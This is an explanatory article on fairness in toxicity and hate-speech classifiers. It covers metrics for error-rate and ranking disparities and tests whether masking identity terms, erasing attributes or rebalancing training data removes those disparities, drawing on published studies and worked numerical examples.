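# Does removing a sensitive attribute or balancing the data eliminate disparities in toxicity classifiers?

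## What toxicity classifiers do and what counts as a disparity

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive, hateful or rude. News sites use these models to screen comments, social networks use them to find posts to take down, and developers of language models use them to filter training text and evaluate their models' output. Hate speech detectors are related models that specifically identify attacks on people for their race, religion, gender or a similar trait.

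Many of these models make more errors on text connected with some social groups than others. Developers can try two obvious remedies: hiding the sensitive attribute from the model (the race, religion, gender or sexual orientation of the author, or of the people a text mentions) or balancing its training data. Whether either one eliminates the disparity depends a good deal on which disparity one means and how one measures it.

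### From comments to a decision

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, documented nearly every step of building such a model. They wanted to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They had 63 million comments, too many to pay people to read, and only about 1% of a random sample were attacks. So they took 37,611 random comments and added 78,126 that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of each block. About 17% of the added comments were attacks. Adding comments from a source with more attacks is hard to avoid when abuse is rare, but the builder's choice of source then determines which words appear in the comments labeled toxic.

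At least ten crowdworkers then judged each comment. They agreed only moderately: Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, came to 0.45. If seven of ten people call a comment an attack, the builder can record a plain "attack" by majority vote or can record 0.7. The choice fixes what the score will mean later. A model trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most readers would call the comment an attack, while a model trained on shares estimates what fraction of readers would. (Neither number measures how bad the attack is.)

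During training, the model turns the text into features, which for Wulczyn and colleagues were short runs of letters or words, and gives each feature a weight. Newer classifiers start from a pretrained language model instead, but the objective is usually still cross-entropy. For a label y and a score p, the penalty is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which grows as the score moves away from the label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. Any word correlated with the toxic label in the training data helps lower the penalty, whether or not the word makes a text toxic.

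A toxicity score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. The Coral Project's comment software for news sites, for example, applies a default threshold of 0.8 to scores from Perspective API (*Toxic Comments*), a free Google service scheduled to close on December 31, 2026 (Jigsaw, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). If a comment exceeds the threshold, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still exceeds it, the comment goes to a human moderator. Researchers also pick thresholds, often with little justification. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe a habit of using thresholds such as 0.7, which papers often fail to report.

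Large platforms separate prediction from decision. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Moving the threshold for removal reduces one type of error, missed violations or wrongful removals, but increases the other. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need higher confidence before removing a post. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* quotes him accepting that the company would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent posts.

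Who is harmed also depends on how the score is used. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high. On a site that deletes comments that score above a threshold, people who use the word lose their comments. On a site where moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same people might have their comments published sooner than everyone else's. The paper therefore distinguishes "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of its use. The metrics below measure only unintended bias.

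### Three disparities

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three different patterns of error.

A *mention disparity* concerns text that names a group, whatever group the writer belongs to. If a classifier flags "My brother is gay and his wedding was lovely" but passes the same sentence with "tall" in place of "gay", the identity term caused the flag.

An *authorship disparity* concerns text that members of a group write, whatever its topic. "He be killin it every damn game, can't even lie" praises an athlete and contains no identity term. It is written in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar, spelling and vocabulary. If a classifier flags it more readily than the same praise in standard spelling, AAE speakers lose more harmless posts than other people do.

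*Under-protection* concerns abuse aimed at a group. The remark "Funny how we all needed new locks once the immigrant families moved in" is hostile but contains no rude words. If a classifier misses remarks like this about immigrants more often than it misses abuse of other people, immigrants who use the site see more abuse than other users do.

The wedding and athlete examples show false alarms, and the locks example shows a miss. One model can make both errors with the same group, flagging harmless sentences that name immigrants and passing hostile ones that avoid slurs. Mention and authorship disparities also require different data. To measure a mention disparity, a researcher needs only the text and either a list of terms or annotators who note which groups a comment refers to. Measuring an authorship disparity requires some knowledge of who wrote the text, which researchers seldom have,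 so they rely on self-reports or guesses from dialect. Dixon and colleagues chose to study identity terms partly because information about authors and readers is commonly unavailable.

### The corpora that recur

Four datasets turn up throughout the research, and they don't measure the same thing.

The *Wikipedia talk page* corpus exists in several versions. Wulczyn and colleagues labelled 115,737 comments for personal attacks. Dixon and colleagues trained on 127,820 comments labelled as toxic or not, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. They also created a synthetic test set of about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting some 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]".

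In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released *Civil Comments*, a dataset of about 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels, from the news-site commenting service of the same name. For 450,000 of them, annotators also marked which identities the comment refers to, so "same-sex marriage" counts as a reference even though a list of identity terms would miss it. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, compared with about 14% of those that refer to women and 28% of those that refer to gay people.

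*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 80,000 tweets from the spring of 2017, each with five judgments of whether it is abusive, hateful, spam or normal. One in eight came from a boosted sample of tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Nearly half of the annotators were Venezuelan and about a tenth were American, which may have affected how they read American dialects.

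*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3. Each group has roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 benign sentences, and about 98% of all the sentences contain no profanity or slurs. Except in a subset that people checked, each label shows only whether GPT-3 was prompted to write a toxic or a benign sentence.

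A classifier trained on one of these corpora and tested on another will make apparent errors that reflect different definitions. For example, a cheerful tweet that swears without targeting anyone may be abusive under Founta and colleagues' scheme, which counts profanity that expresses intense emotion, but it is not hate speech.

### Error rates

Suppose a site has fixed its threshold. Every comment then falls into one of four boxes: toxic and flagged (a true positive, TP), benign and flagged (a false positive, FP), benign and passed (a true negative, TN), or toxic and passed (a false negative, FN). Two rates matter most:

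- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign texts that the classifier flags.
- False negative rate: FNR = FN / (FN + TP), the share of toxic texts that it lets through.

Accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by all texts, can hide differences in both. Here are invented counts for 1,000 comments that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B, with 200 toxic comments in each set:

| | Mentions group A | Mentions group B |
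|---|---|---|
| Benign, passed (TN) | 720 | 780 |
| Benign, flagged (FP) | 80 | 20 |
| Toxic, flagged (TP) | 180 | 120 |
| Toxic, passed (FN) | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 900/1,000 = 90% | 900/1,000 = 90% |
| FPR | 80/800 = 10% | 20/800 = 2.5% |
| FNR | 20/200 = 10% | 80/200 = 40% |

The classifier is right for 90% of the comments that mention each group. But it flags harmless comments that mention group A four times as often as harmless comments that mention group B, and it misses toxic comments that mention group B four times as often as toxic comments that mention group A.

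Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, measure such a difference as a plain gap, |FPR of one group − FPR of the other|, which is 7.5 percentage points here. With many groups, Dixon and colleagues add up each group's distance from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR of group t|, summed over all groups t.

The overall FPR in the table is 100/1,600, or 6.25%, so the sum is 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.5 points. The false negative equality difference is calculated the same way and comes to 30 points. Because these are sums, they grow with the number of terms on the list, and totals from papers with different lists aren't comparable.

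The gap in error rates depends on the classifier's threshold. If the threshold is above every score, the classifier flags nothing, so all FPRs are zero and the FPR gap disappears, but the classifier is useless. More realistic changes to the threshold can also shrink or widen the gap. Dixon and colleagues use the equal error rate threshold, where FPR and FNR match on a general test set. This is a reasonable convention, but few moderators would choose their threshold that way.

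Researchers can also test single sentences. In a counterfactual test, the researcher changes only the identity term, as in the wedding example, and checks whether the score changes. This isolates the effect of the term, but it can't detect a disparity between groups of authors when the text contains no identity term to swap.

### Ranking metrics

To avoid depending on a threshold, Borkan and colleagues based their metrics on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means that the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

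Their idea was to control where the two texts come from. Write G⁺ and G⁻ for the toxic and benign texts that mention a given group, and B⁺ and B⁻ for the toxic and benign texts in the background, meaning the rest of the data. Then:

- Subgroup AUC = P(score of G⁺ > score of G⁻). Both texts mention the group, so this shows whether the model can tell abuse from harmless talk within it.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) = P(score of B⁺ > score of G⁻). It falls when harmless texts about the group outscore real abuse elsewhere, which at many thresholds means false positives.
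- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) = P(score of G⁺ > score of B⁻). It falls when abuse that mentions the group scores below harmless background text, which tends to mean false negatives.

If two toxic background comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and two benign comments about the group score 0.7 and 0.2, the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four toxic-benign pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7). The BPSN AUC is therefore 3/4.

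The subgroup AUC on its own can miss a serious problem. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulated cases, the model raises all scores for a group by the same large amount. The subgroup AUC stays at a perfect 1.0, since the order within the group hasn't changed, while the BPSN AUC drops to 0.76. With a smaller shift, the BPSN AUC is 0.99. For that case they offer the average equality gap, which compares toxic texts only with toxic texts, or benign only with benign. For toxic texts it is 1/2 − P(score of B⁺ > score of G⁺). It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 as the ideal. In the small-shift case it is 0.42, which indicates a large bias even though the BPSN AUC is nearly perfect.

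Before these metrics there was pinned AUC, which older papers still report. Dixon and colleagues defined it by mixing equal numbers of texts from the group and from the full dataset, then taking the AUC of the mixture:

pinned AUC of g = AUC(s(D_g) + s(D)), with |s(D_g)| = |s(D)|,

where D is the full dataset, D_g the part that mentions group g, and s a random sample. The same team soon found a flaw. In Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, they show that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: one for the full dataset, one for the subgroup and two for the cross-comparisons. The weights depend on how many toxic and benign texts each part contains. They deleted half of the benign template sentences with the word "gay" from a test set and left the classifier alone, and its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The model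 hadn't improved; the test had changed. Pinned AUC is therefore safe only where every group has the same share of toxic texts, as in the template set, and Civil Comments is nowhere near that. Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC don't have this weakness, because each always pairs one toxic text with one benign text from fixed sources.

Another limit is that an AUC averages over all pairs of comments, while a site that removes comments scoring above 0.9 acts only on the top of the scale. A model's BPSN AUC could improve if the scores of most harmless comments fell from 0.4 to 0.1 while a few rose above 0.9, and the writers of those few would be worse off.

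### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency it seems to state: of texts scored 0.8, about 80% are toxic. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from that ideal. Sort the texts into bins by score and compute

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |mean score in bin k − share of toxic texts in bin k|,

where n_k is the number of texts in bin k and n the total. A bin that holds a tenth of the texts, with a mean score of 0.8 and a toxic share of 0.6, adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, uses 15 bins and defines the disparity as the group's ECE minus the background's. One caution applies to small groups. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations add up where they might have cancelled, and a group with a hundred texts spread over 15 bins will show some calibration error even if the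 model is perfect.

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. For example, squaring every score a model gives keeps the texts in the same order, so all the AUCs stay the same. But a score of 0.8 becomes 0.64, which changes the calibration.

All these metrics also assume that the test labels are correct, which Borkan and colleagues flag as a significant assumption. If annotators mark harmless text in one dialect as toxic more often than harmless text in another (label bias), a classifier that reproduces their labels will have no disparity by these metrics.

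### The question, made exact

*Attribute removal* can mean leaving the author's group out of the model's inputs, masking the identity terms in the text, or erasing information about the group from the model's internal representation. *Rebalancing* means adding, dropping, rewriting or reweighting training examples until the groups appear equally often, or equally often with the toxic label.

These remedies affect the three disparities differently. In a mention disparity, the attribute is a word in the comment, so a developer can mask it. In an authorship disparity, there may be nothing to withhold. Wulczyn and colleagues gave their model only the text of each comment, so it never had the author's race or gender. In under-protection, masking can hide the target of an attack. Without the word "immigrant", the sentence about the locks reads as a complaint about new neighbours.

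Eliminating a disparity means bringing the difference to zero on a stated metric for every group in question, while reducing it only means making the difference smaller. Cutting an FPR gap from 7.5 points to 2 is a reduction that helps the people whose comments now stay up, but it does not eliminate the disparity. A statistically insignificant gap doesn't establish elimination either if the test is small. With 100 benign comments from a group and an observed FPR of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points, which is wide enough to hide most of the gap in the table above.

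Closing the gap can also do more harm than good. Suppose the developer of the classifier in that table lowers the threshold for group B alone, until the classifier flags 80 harmless comments about each group. Both FPRs are now 10%, but the classifier flags 60 more harmless comments about group B and no fewer about group A. The lower threshold may also catch more of the abuse aimed at group B.

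## Theory: when deleting an attribute or balancing data can equalise errors

A classifier gives weight to a word because the word helps it predict the training labels. Deleting the word prevents the classifier from using it, and balancing the data makes the word useless for prediction. Either way, the classifier should then rely on whatever actually makes a comment toxic. Theorists can state fairly precisely when this works, and toxicity data can violate those conditions in several ways.

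### When the remedies work

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments, 1,000 mention gay people. Of these, 280 (28%) are toxic, compared with 720 (8%) of the other 9,000. These rates are close to those in Civil Comments. Training on this data rewards a model for raising the score of any comment that mentions gay people, because such comments are more than three times as likely as the others to be labelled toxic.

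Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study joint balancing, which breaks this link. Write Y for the label and Z for whether a comment mentions the group. Each example gets the weight

P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

which is how common its combination of label and group would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is.

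| | Comments | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, toxic | 280 | 0.36 | 100 |
| Mention, benign | 720 | 1.25 | 900 |
| No mention, toxic | 720 | 1.25 | 900 |
| No mention, benign | 8,280 | 0.98 | 8,100 |

The weighted toxic share is now 10% with or without a mention. Dropping or adding comments can produce the same proportions.

Balancing the labels alone is not enough, and it can make the groups less balanced. Suppose a quarter of the comments in a dataset are toxic, and every toxic comment mentions a certain group, as do a third of the benign ones. Half of all comments mention the group. Duplicating toxic comments until they make up half of the data raises that share to two thirds, and a mention is still a strong sign of toxicity.

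To see why joint balancing can equalise errors, suppose each comment has some content w, such as insults or threats, whose frequency depends only on the label, and a cue c, such as an identity term, whose frequency depends only on the group. In the balanced data, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | w, c) ∝ P(Y) P(w | Y) × Σ P(Z) P(c | Z), summed over the values of Z.

The sum depends on the cue but not the label, so it scales the toxic and benign probabilities by the same factor and cancels. The best possible score therefore depends on w alone. Benign comments have the same mix of content in both groups, so they get the same mix of scores, and the false positive rates match at every threshold. The same holds for toxic comments and false negative rates. Deleting c also equalises the error rates under these assumptions, because the remaining content differs between the groups only to the extent that their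 shares of toxic comments differ.

The argument holds only if the labels are correct, one cue is the only link between the group and the label, and the data include examples of every kind of text. Giving 720 benign comments a weight of 1.25 doesn't add any new kinds of benign comment. If all 720 are wedding announcements, the model still has no evidence about harmless arguments over gay rights.

When Schrouff and colleagues built data that met the conditions, balancing almost eliminated the disparity. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They added red noise to 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones, and blue noise to the rest. The difference in scores between red and blue images with the same label averaged 0.54. On balanced data, it fell to 0.02, and accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 38% to 84%.

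Toxicity labels may fit this model less well. A digit's identity determines what the image looks like, but an annotator reads a comment and then labels it. Schrouff and colleagues show that their conditions usually fail when the text causes the label. They tested one such task, predicting whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, and planted a cue by adding a meaningless suffix to common words. Balancing cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.06, while accuracy on data like each model's own training data fell from 66% to 57%. Some of the lost accuracy had come from the planted cue. On neutral data, the balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 58% against 56%.

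### Proxies

Deleting an attribute does little if other features reveal it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call ignoring attributes such as race or sex "fairness through blindness" and describe how it fails when there are redundant encodings, meaning other data that reveal the same attribute. For example, removing the fields for sex and romantic interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study predicted this from the orientation of his male friends. In redlining, an older example, a lender that refuses a whole neighbourhood can exclude its Black residents without asking anyone's race.

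In text, spelling and vocabulary can also reveal the writer's group. Suppose group A writes 200 of every 1,000 comments and uses a certain spelling in 60% of them, while everyone else uses it in 2% of theirs. Then 120 comments by group A and 16 by other people contain the spelling, so from this one feature, out of thousands, a model can infer with 88% probability that the writer belongs to group A.

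A proxy for the sensitive attribute, such as spelling, doesn't create a disparity by itself. The model gives weight to the proxy only if it helps predict the label, so balancing the data looks like a better remedy than deleting the attribute, although balancing also fails when a feature signals both the group and toxicity.

Schrouff and colleagues give a small mathematical example that can be applied to comments. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of toxic and benign comments from groups A and B, all correctly labelled. A swear word appears in every toxic comment. It also appears in every benign comment by group A, whose members swear at each other in a friendly way, but in none by group B. If the model's only input is whether the word appears, the best score for comments that contain it is 2/3, because two thirds of them are toxic, and the best score for the rest is 0. At a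 threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every benign comment by group A and none by group B, even though the data are balanced and correctly labelled.

A model that uses the surrounding words can do better than this if those words show who is joking, but sometimes they don't. A reclaimed slur (one that members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility) can appear in the same sentence whether the writer belongs to the group or is attacking it. A classifier without information about the author has to give both comments the same score, so withholding the attribute guarantees an error that using it might have avoided.

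Dwork and colleagues propose requiring similar treatment of similar cases instead of hiding the attribute. Let d(x, y) be a distance that measures how different two cases are for the task at hand, and let M(x) be the classifier's probabilities of each outcome for case x. They require

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If a site decides that "My brother is gay and his wedding was lovely" and the version with "tall" are equally acceptable, their distance is 0 and they must get the same treatment. If it decides that a slur from a friend differs from a slur from an attacker, the condition allows different scores.

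The hard part is defining the distance, because someone has to decide which comments are alike. The rule makes that moderation policy explicit but doesn't supply it. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a distance measure one of the most challenging aspects of their approach, and they expect that comparisons across groups may need human insight and domain knowledge.

### Labels that err by group

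Balancing uses the labels to decide what counts as balanced. If annotators make more mistakes on one group's text, it equalises the wrong quantity.

In an invented example, dialects A and B each have 1,000 comments, of which 100 are truly toxic. Annotators mark all the toxic comments as toxic, but they also mark 20% of the benign comments in dialect A and 5% of those in dialect B. Studies of annotators have found errors in this direction. The labelled toxic rates are 28% and 14.5%, so a developer who trusts the labels sees an imbalance and lowers dialect A's rate to 14.5%, for example by dropping comments labelled toxic at random or by adding correctly labelled benign ones.

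| | A, original | A, after dropping | A, after adding | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic, labelled toxic | 100 | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| Benign, labelled toxic | 180 | 78 | 180 | 45 |
| Benign, labelled benign | 720 | 720 | 1,651 | 855 |
| Share labelled toxic | 28% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Share of benign comments mislabelled | 20% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 5% |

Either way, the gap in mislabelling shrinks from 15 points to about 5. Although the two dialects now have the same rate of toxic labels, benign comments in dialect A are still almost twice as likely to be labelled toxic as those in dialect B. The developer has also made the rates of true toxicity unequal. They were the same originally, but truly toxic comments now make up about 5% of dialect A and 10% of dialect B.

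How much this affects the classifier depends on whether the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern. If the mistakes are random, benign comments should score about 0.1 in dialect A and 0.05 in dialect B, so a threshold of 0.5 flags neither. But suppose the 180 mislabelled comments in dialect A are exactly the benign ones that contain a swear word used in a friendly way. Dropping comments leaves 78 of these, all labelled toxic, so training on the remaining data should not lower the word's score. The classifier would still flag about 20% of benign comments in dialect A.

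Adding comments works better in this case. If the word is as common in the 931 new benign comments as it was in the old ones, about 186 of them contain it and are labelled benign, compared with 180 comments that contain it and are labelled toxic. If we ignore truly toxic comments that contain the word, its score drops to just under 0.5. So two datasets with the same 9.8% error rate can produce very different classifiers.

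Models tolerate generic label noise much better than systematic label bias, a distinction drawn in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026). In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias damaged fairness considerably more than a shortage of data from the disadvantaged group. With even weak label noise, leaving that group out of the training set became preferable to including it. Neither paper concerns toxicity, but the same problem applies there. A developer who balances a dataset by collecting more comments in dialect A and sending them to the same annotators may just add more wrong labels.

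One theoretical approach to learning from biased labels uses the group attribute instead of hiding it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training for the lowest error subject to equal opportunity, which requires that people who deserve the favourable outcome receive it at the same rate in each group. In moderation, this means benign comments in both dialects must pass equally often. The developer can check this only against the biased labels, but that can be enough if annotators mislabel benign comments at random. Those still labelled benign are then a fair sample of all benign comments in their dialect, so equalising the pass rate on the sample equalises it overall.

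The paper proves that this constraint recovers the best classifier under certain conditions, for example when the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and random noise affects fewer than a quarter of the labels. The argument fails for the swear word, though, if annotators mislabel every benign comment that contains it. The benign-labelled sample then includes none of those comments, so the constraint can't protect them.

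### Words in combination

Even with perfect labels, a developer has to decide which words to balance, such as a list of identity terms or every word in the vocabulary. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend the broader option, arguing that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task because context can always change what the word contributes. With two labels, this means P(Y | word) = 0.5 for every word.

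They also show why more data won't achieve this. Suppose a collection process starts from balanced data but discards, with probability r, each benign comment that contains a given word. The toxic share of the remaining comments with that word is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds, and collecting ten times as much data in the same way makes the estimate more precise without bringing the share back to one half.

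Rewriting comments can help if the rewrites change the label often, but not every time. Gardner and colleagues find that, under strong independence assumptions, the practical way to get unbiased edited data is to change the label in about half of the edits. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where edits changed the label at a median rate of 43% per word, most of the correlations between words and labels disappeared from the edited examples. In movie reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the edited examples looked about as biased as the originals.

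Single words are only the beginning, however. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show with a tiny sentiment dataset that every word can be balanced while pairs of words predict the label perfectly. The same thing can happen with identity terms. Imagine a training set with equal numbers of these comments:

| Words in the comment | Label |
|---|---|
| "Muslim" and "family" | Benign |
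| "Muslim" and "country" | Toxic |
| "Irish" and "family" | Toxic |
| "Irish" and "country" | Benign |

Each word appears equally often in toxic and benign comments, so an audit of single words finds no imbalance. But a model can fit the data by memorising pairs of words, and it will then flag "Muslims across the country celebrated Eid" as toxic.

Balancing pairs of words would require benign comments that contain both "Muslim" and "country", and triples would then need balancing too. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that if a developer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the data predicts the label any more, so a classifier has nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the harmful correlations and keeps the useful ones.

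Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found that this problem also occurs in practice. They reweighted datasets for two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and spotting duplicate questions, to make thousands of words less predictive at once. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the average gap between a word's label shares and the overall label shares fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but the gap for a random sample of two-word phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122. The gap for phrases grew in all three datasets where the reweighting had worked on single words, and models trained on two of the three still showed very strong evidence of word bias.

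I would not read this as proof that balancing is futile.

The evidence of bias mostly weakened after reweighting, and for pretrained models on the third dataset it disappeared. The statistical test measures how sure one can be that some bias remains, not how large it is. Balancing a list of 50 identity terms is also much easier than balancing thousands of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves say that balancing removes some spurious correlations, and they treat social bias as a case where it is worth trying.

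Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the aim of balancing every word. He distinguishes between whether a word correlates with the label and whether changing the word would change the label. In restaurant reviews, "pizza" may correlate with praise only because reviewers happen to like pizza, while "delicious" does so because of what it means. Similarly, "Muslim" and "scum" may both correlate with toxicity, but replacing "Muslim" with "Irish" usually leaves a comment just as toxic, while replacing "scum" with "nice" usually makes it less toxic. Only the correlation with "Muslim" needs fixing. Eisenstein concludes that people need to use their knowledge of the task to tell these cases apart, because they can't do so from the correlations alone.

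That distinction doesn't sort every word neatly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features in language are misleading on their own but necessary for the right label. "Immigrant" is one of these in the sentence about the new locks, since the word shouldn't raise a comment's score by itself but can't safely be masked there.

Balancing one attribute doesn't remove the label's correlations with other attributes. Schrouff and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, training networks to detect blond hair, which about half of the women and 7% of the men had. Balancing hair colour against gender cut the gap in scores from 0.24 to 0.13 and raised the lowest accuracy in any group from 31% to 67%. They suspect that another attribute, which they had not balanced, explains the remaining gap. A penalty that forced the scores to match across genders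 produced the smallest gap, 0.001, but the lowest accuracy in any group fell to 15%.

### Different base rates

The share of toxic text can differ between groups in the comments a classifier is used on, as well as in its training data. Comments that mention gay people may be abusive more often than comments that mention accountants, and balancing the training set doesn't change that difference in what people post.

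Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relevant identity for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Let p be the toxic share of a group's comments (its base rate). Let TPR be the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, or 1 − FNR, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged comments that are toxic. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

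The identity follows from counting. If 270 of 1,000 comments about group A are toxic, a classifier with a TPR and a PPV of 0.8 flags 216 of them. Those are 80% of its flags, so it also flags 54 of the 730 benign comments, an FPR of 7.4%. If 70 of 1,000 comments about group B are toxic, the same TPR and PPV give 56 correct flags and 14 false ones among 930 benign comments, an FPR of 1.5%. Benign comments about group A are about five times as likely to be flagged, although the classifier catches the same share of toxic comments in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

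A site could equalise the error rates instead. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% for both groups, about 14% of the flags on comments about group A would be wrong, compared with 45% for group B. If the groups' base rates differ, an imperfect classifier that flags anything correctly can't have the same FPR, FNR and PPV for both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with no threshold applied. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, benign cases have the same average score in both groups, and toxic cases do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Their examples are defendants, patients and people who see advertisements, but the same mathematics applies to toxicity scores.

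A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of benign comments and y the average score of toxic ones, the same for both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

p = (1 − p)x + py, and therefore p = x/(1 + x − y).

The right-hand side contains nothing specific to a group, so both groups must have the same p unless the denominator is zero. A zero denominator requires x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. That isn't possible when annotators agree as little as those of Wulczyn and colleagues. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires either nearly equal p or nearly perfect prediction. Deleting the attribute doesn't help, since their result also covers rules that don't have access to the group.

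Balancing hides this conflict during development. Base rates are equal in balanced data, so a model can satisfy every condition on a balanced test set. Suppose a developer balances both groups to a 10% toxic share, and this works as intended, so the score depends only on content. When the model goes into use, the error rates stay equal but the scores are no longer calibrated. If the real toxic shares are 27% for group A and 7% for group B, comments that score 0.5 are toxic about 77% of the time for group A and 40% of the time for group B. Recalibrating the scores for each group would fix that but make the error rates unequal.

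So even perfect balancing amounts to choosing equal error rates over calibration, and whether that's right depends on the site. A user whose harmless comments keep disappearing has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a moderator reviewing flagged comments has reason to care about how many of the flags are right. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and reweighting the training data can't determine whose concern should take priority.

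The conflict shrinks as classifiers improve. With TPR and PPV at 0.95 instead of 0.8, the FPRs in the example become 1.8% and 0.4%, and the gap falls from about 6 percentage points to 1.5. Labelling errors can also create part of the conflict. In the dialect example, the labels gave toxic shares of 28% and 14.5%, but the true share was 10% in both dialects. With correct labels, these theorems would not have prevented a classifier from treating the two dialects equally on every measure.

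## Experiments that remove the sensitive attribute

Leaving an author's race or gender out of a toxicity classifier's inputs usually changes nothing, because the classifier receives only the text, which can still carry that information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found such information in DeepMoji, a model that other researchers had trained to predict emoji from 1.2 billion tweets. They trained a small network to identify dialect from DeepMoji's internal representation of each tweet, the list of numbers the model converts the text into. The network distinguished African American English (AAE) from standard American English 84.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, although DeepMoji had not been trained to identify dialect.

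Removing the attribute therefore means changing the text or the model. Researchers have masked the words that name groups, trained models so that their representations reveal less about the group, and removed group information from representations after training. Each approach has reduced some disparities, but none of the experiments below eliminated a gap in error rates.

### Masking identity words

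Masking identity terms is suited to disparities in how a classifier scores texts that mention different groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) tried three ways to close the gap in a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

*Blindness* replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. The model can see that a comment names a group but not which one. *Counterfactual augmentation* keeps the words and adds copies of the training comments with the identity term swapped and the label unchanged. *Counterfactual logit pairing* (CLP) also keeps the words, but it penalises the model for reacting to a swap. For each training comment x, a program swaps the identity terms at random to make x′, and training minimises

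Σ loss(x) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the logit, the model's output before a final function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The larger λ is, the more the model gains by ignoring which group a comment names.

Garg and colleagues trained each model ten times on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested fairness on comments from another forum, where identity terms are more common. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others. In the table, "score change" is the average change in a short benign comment's score when one identity term replaces another. The last two columns give the average difference in error rates between pairs of terms, in percentage points.

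| | Score change, training terms | Score change, held-out terms | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
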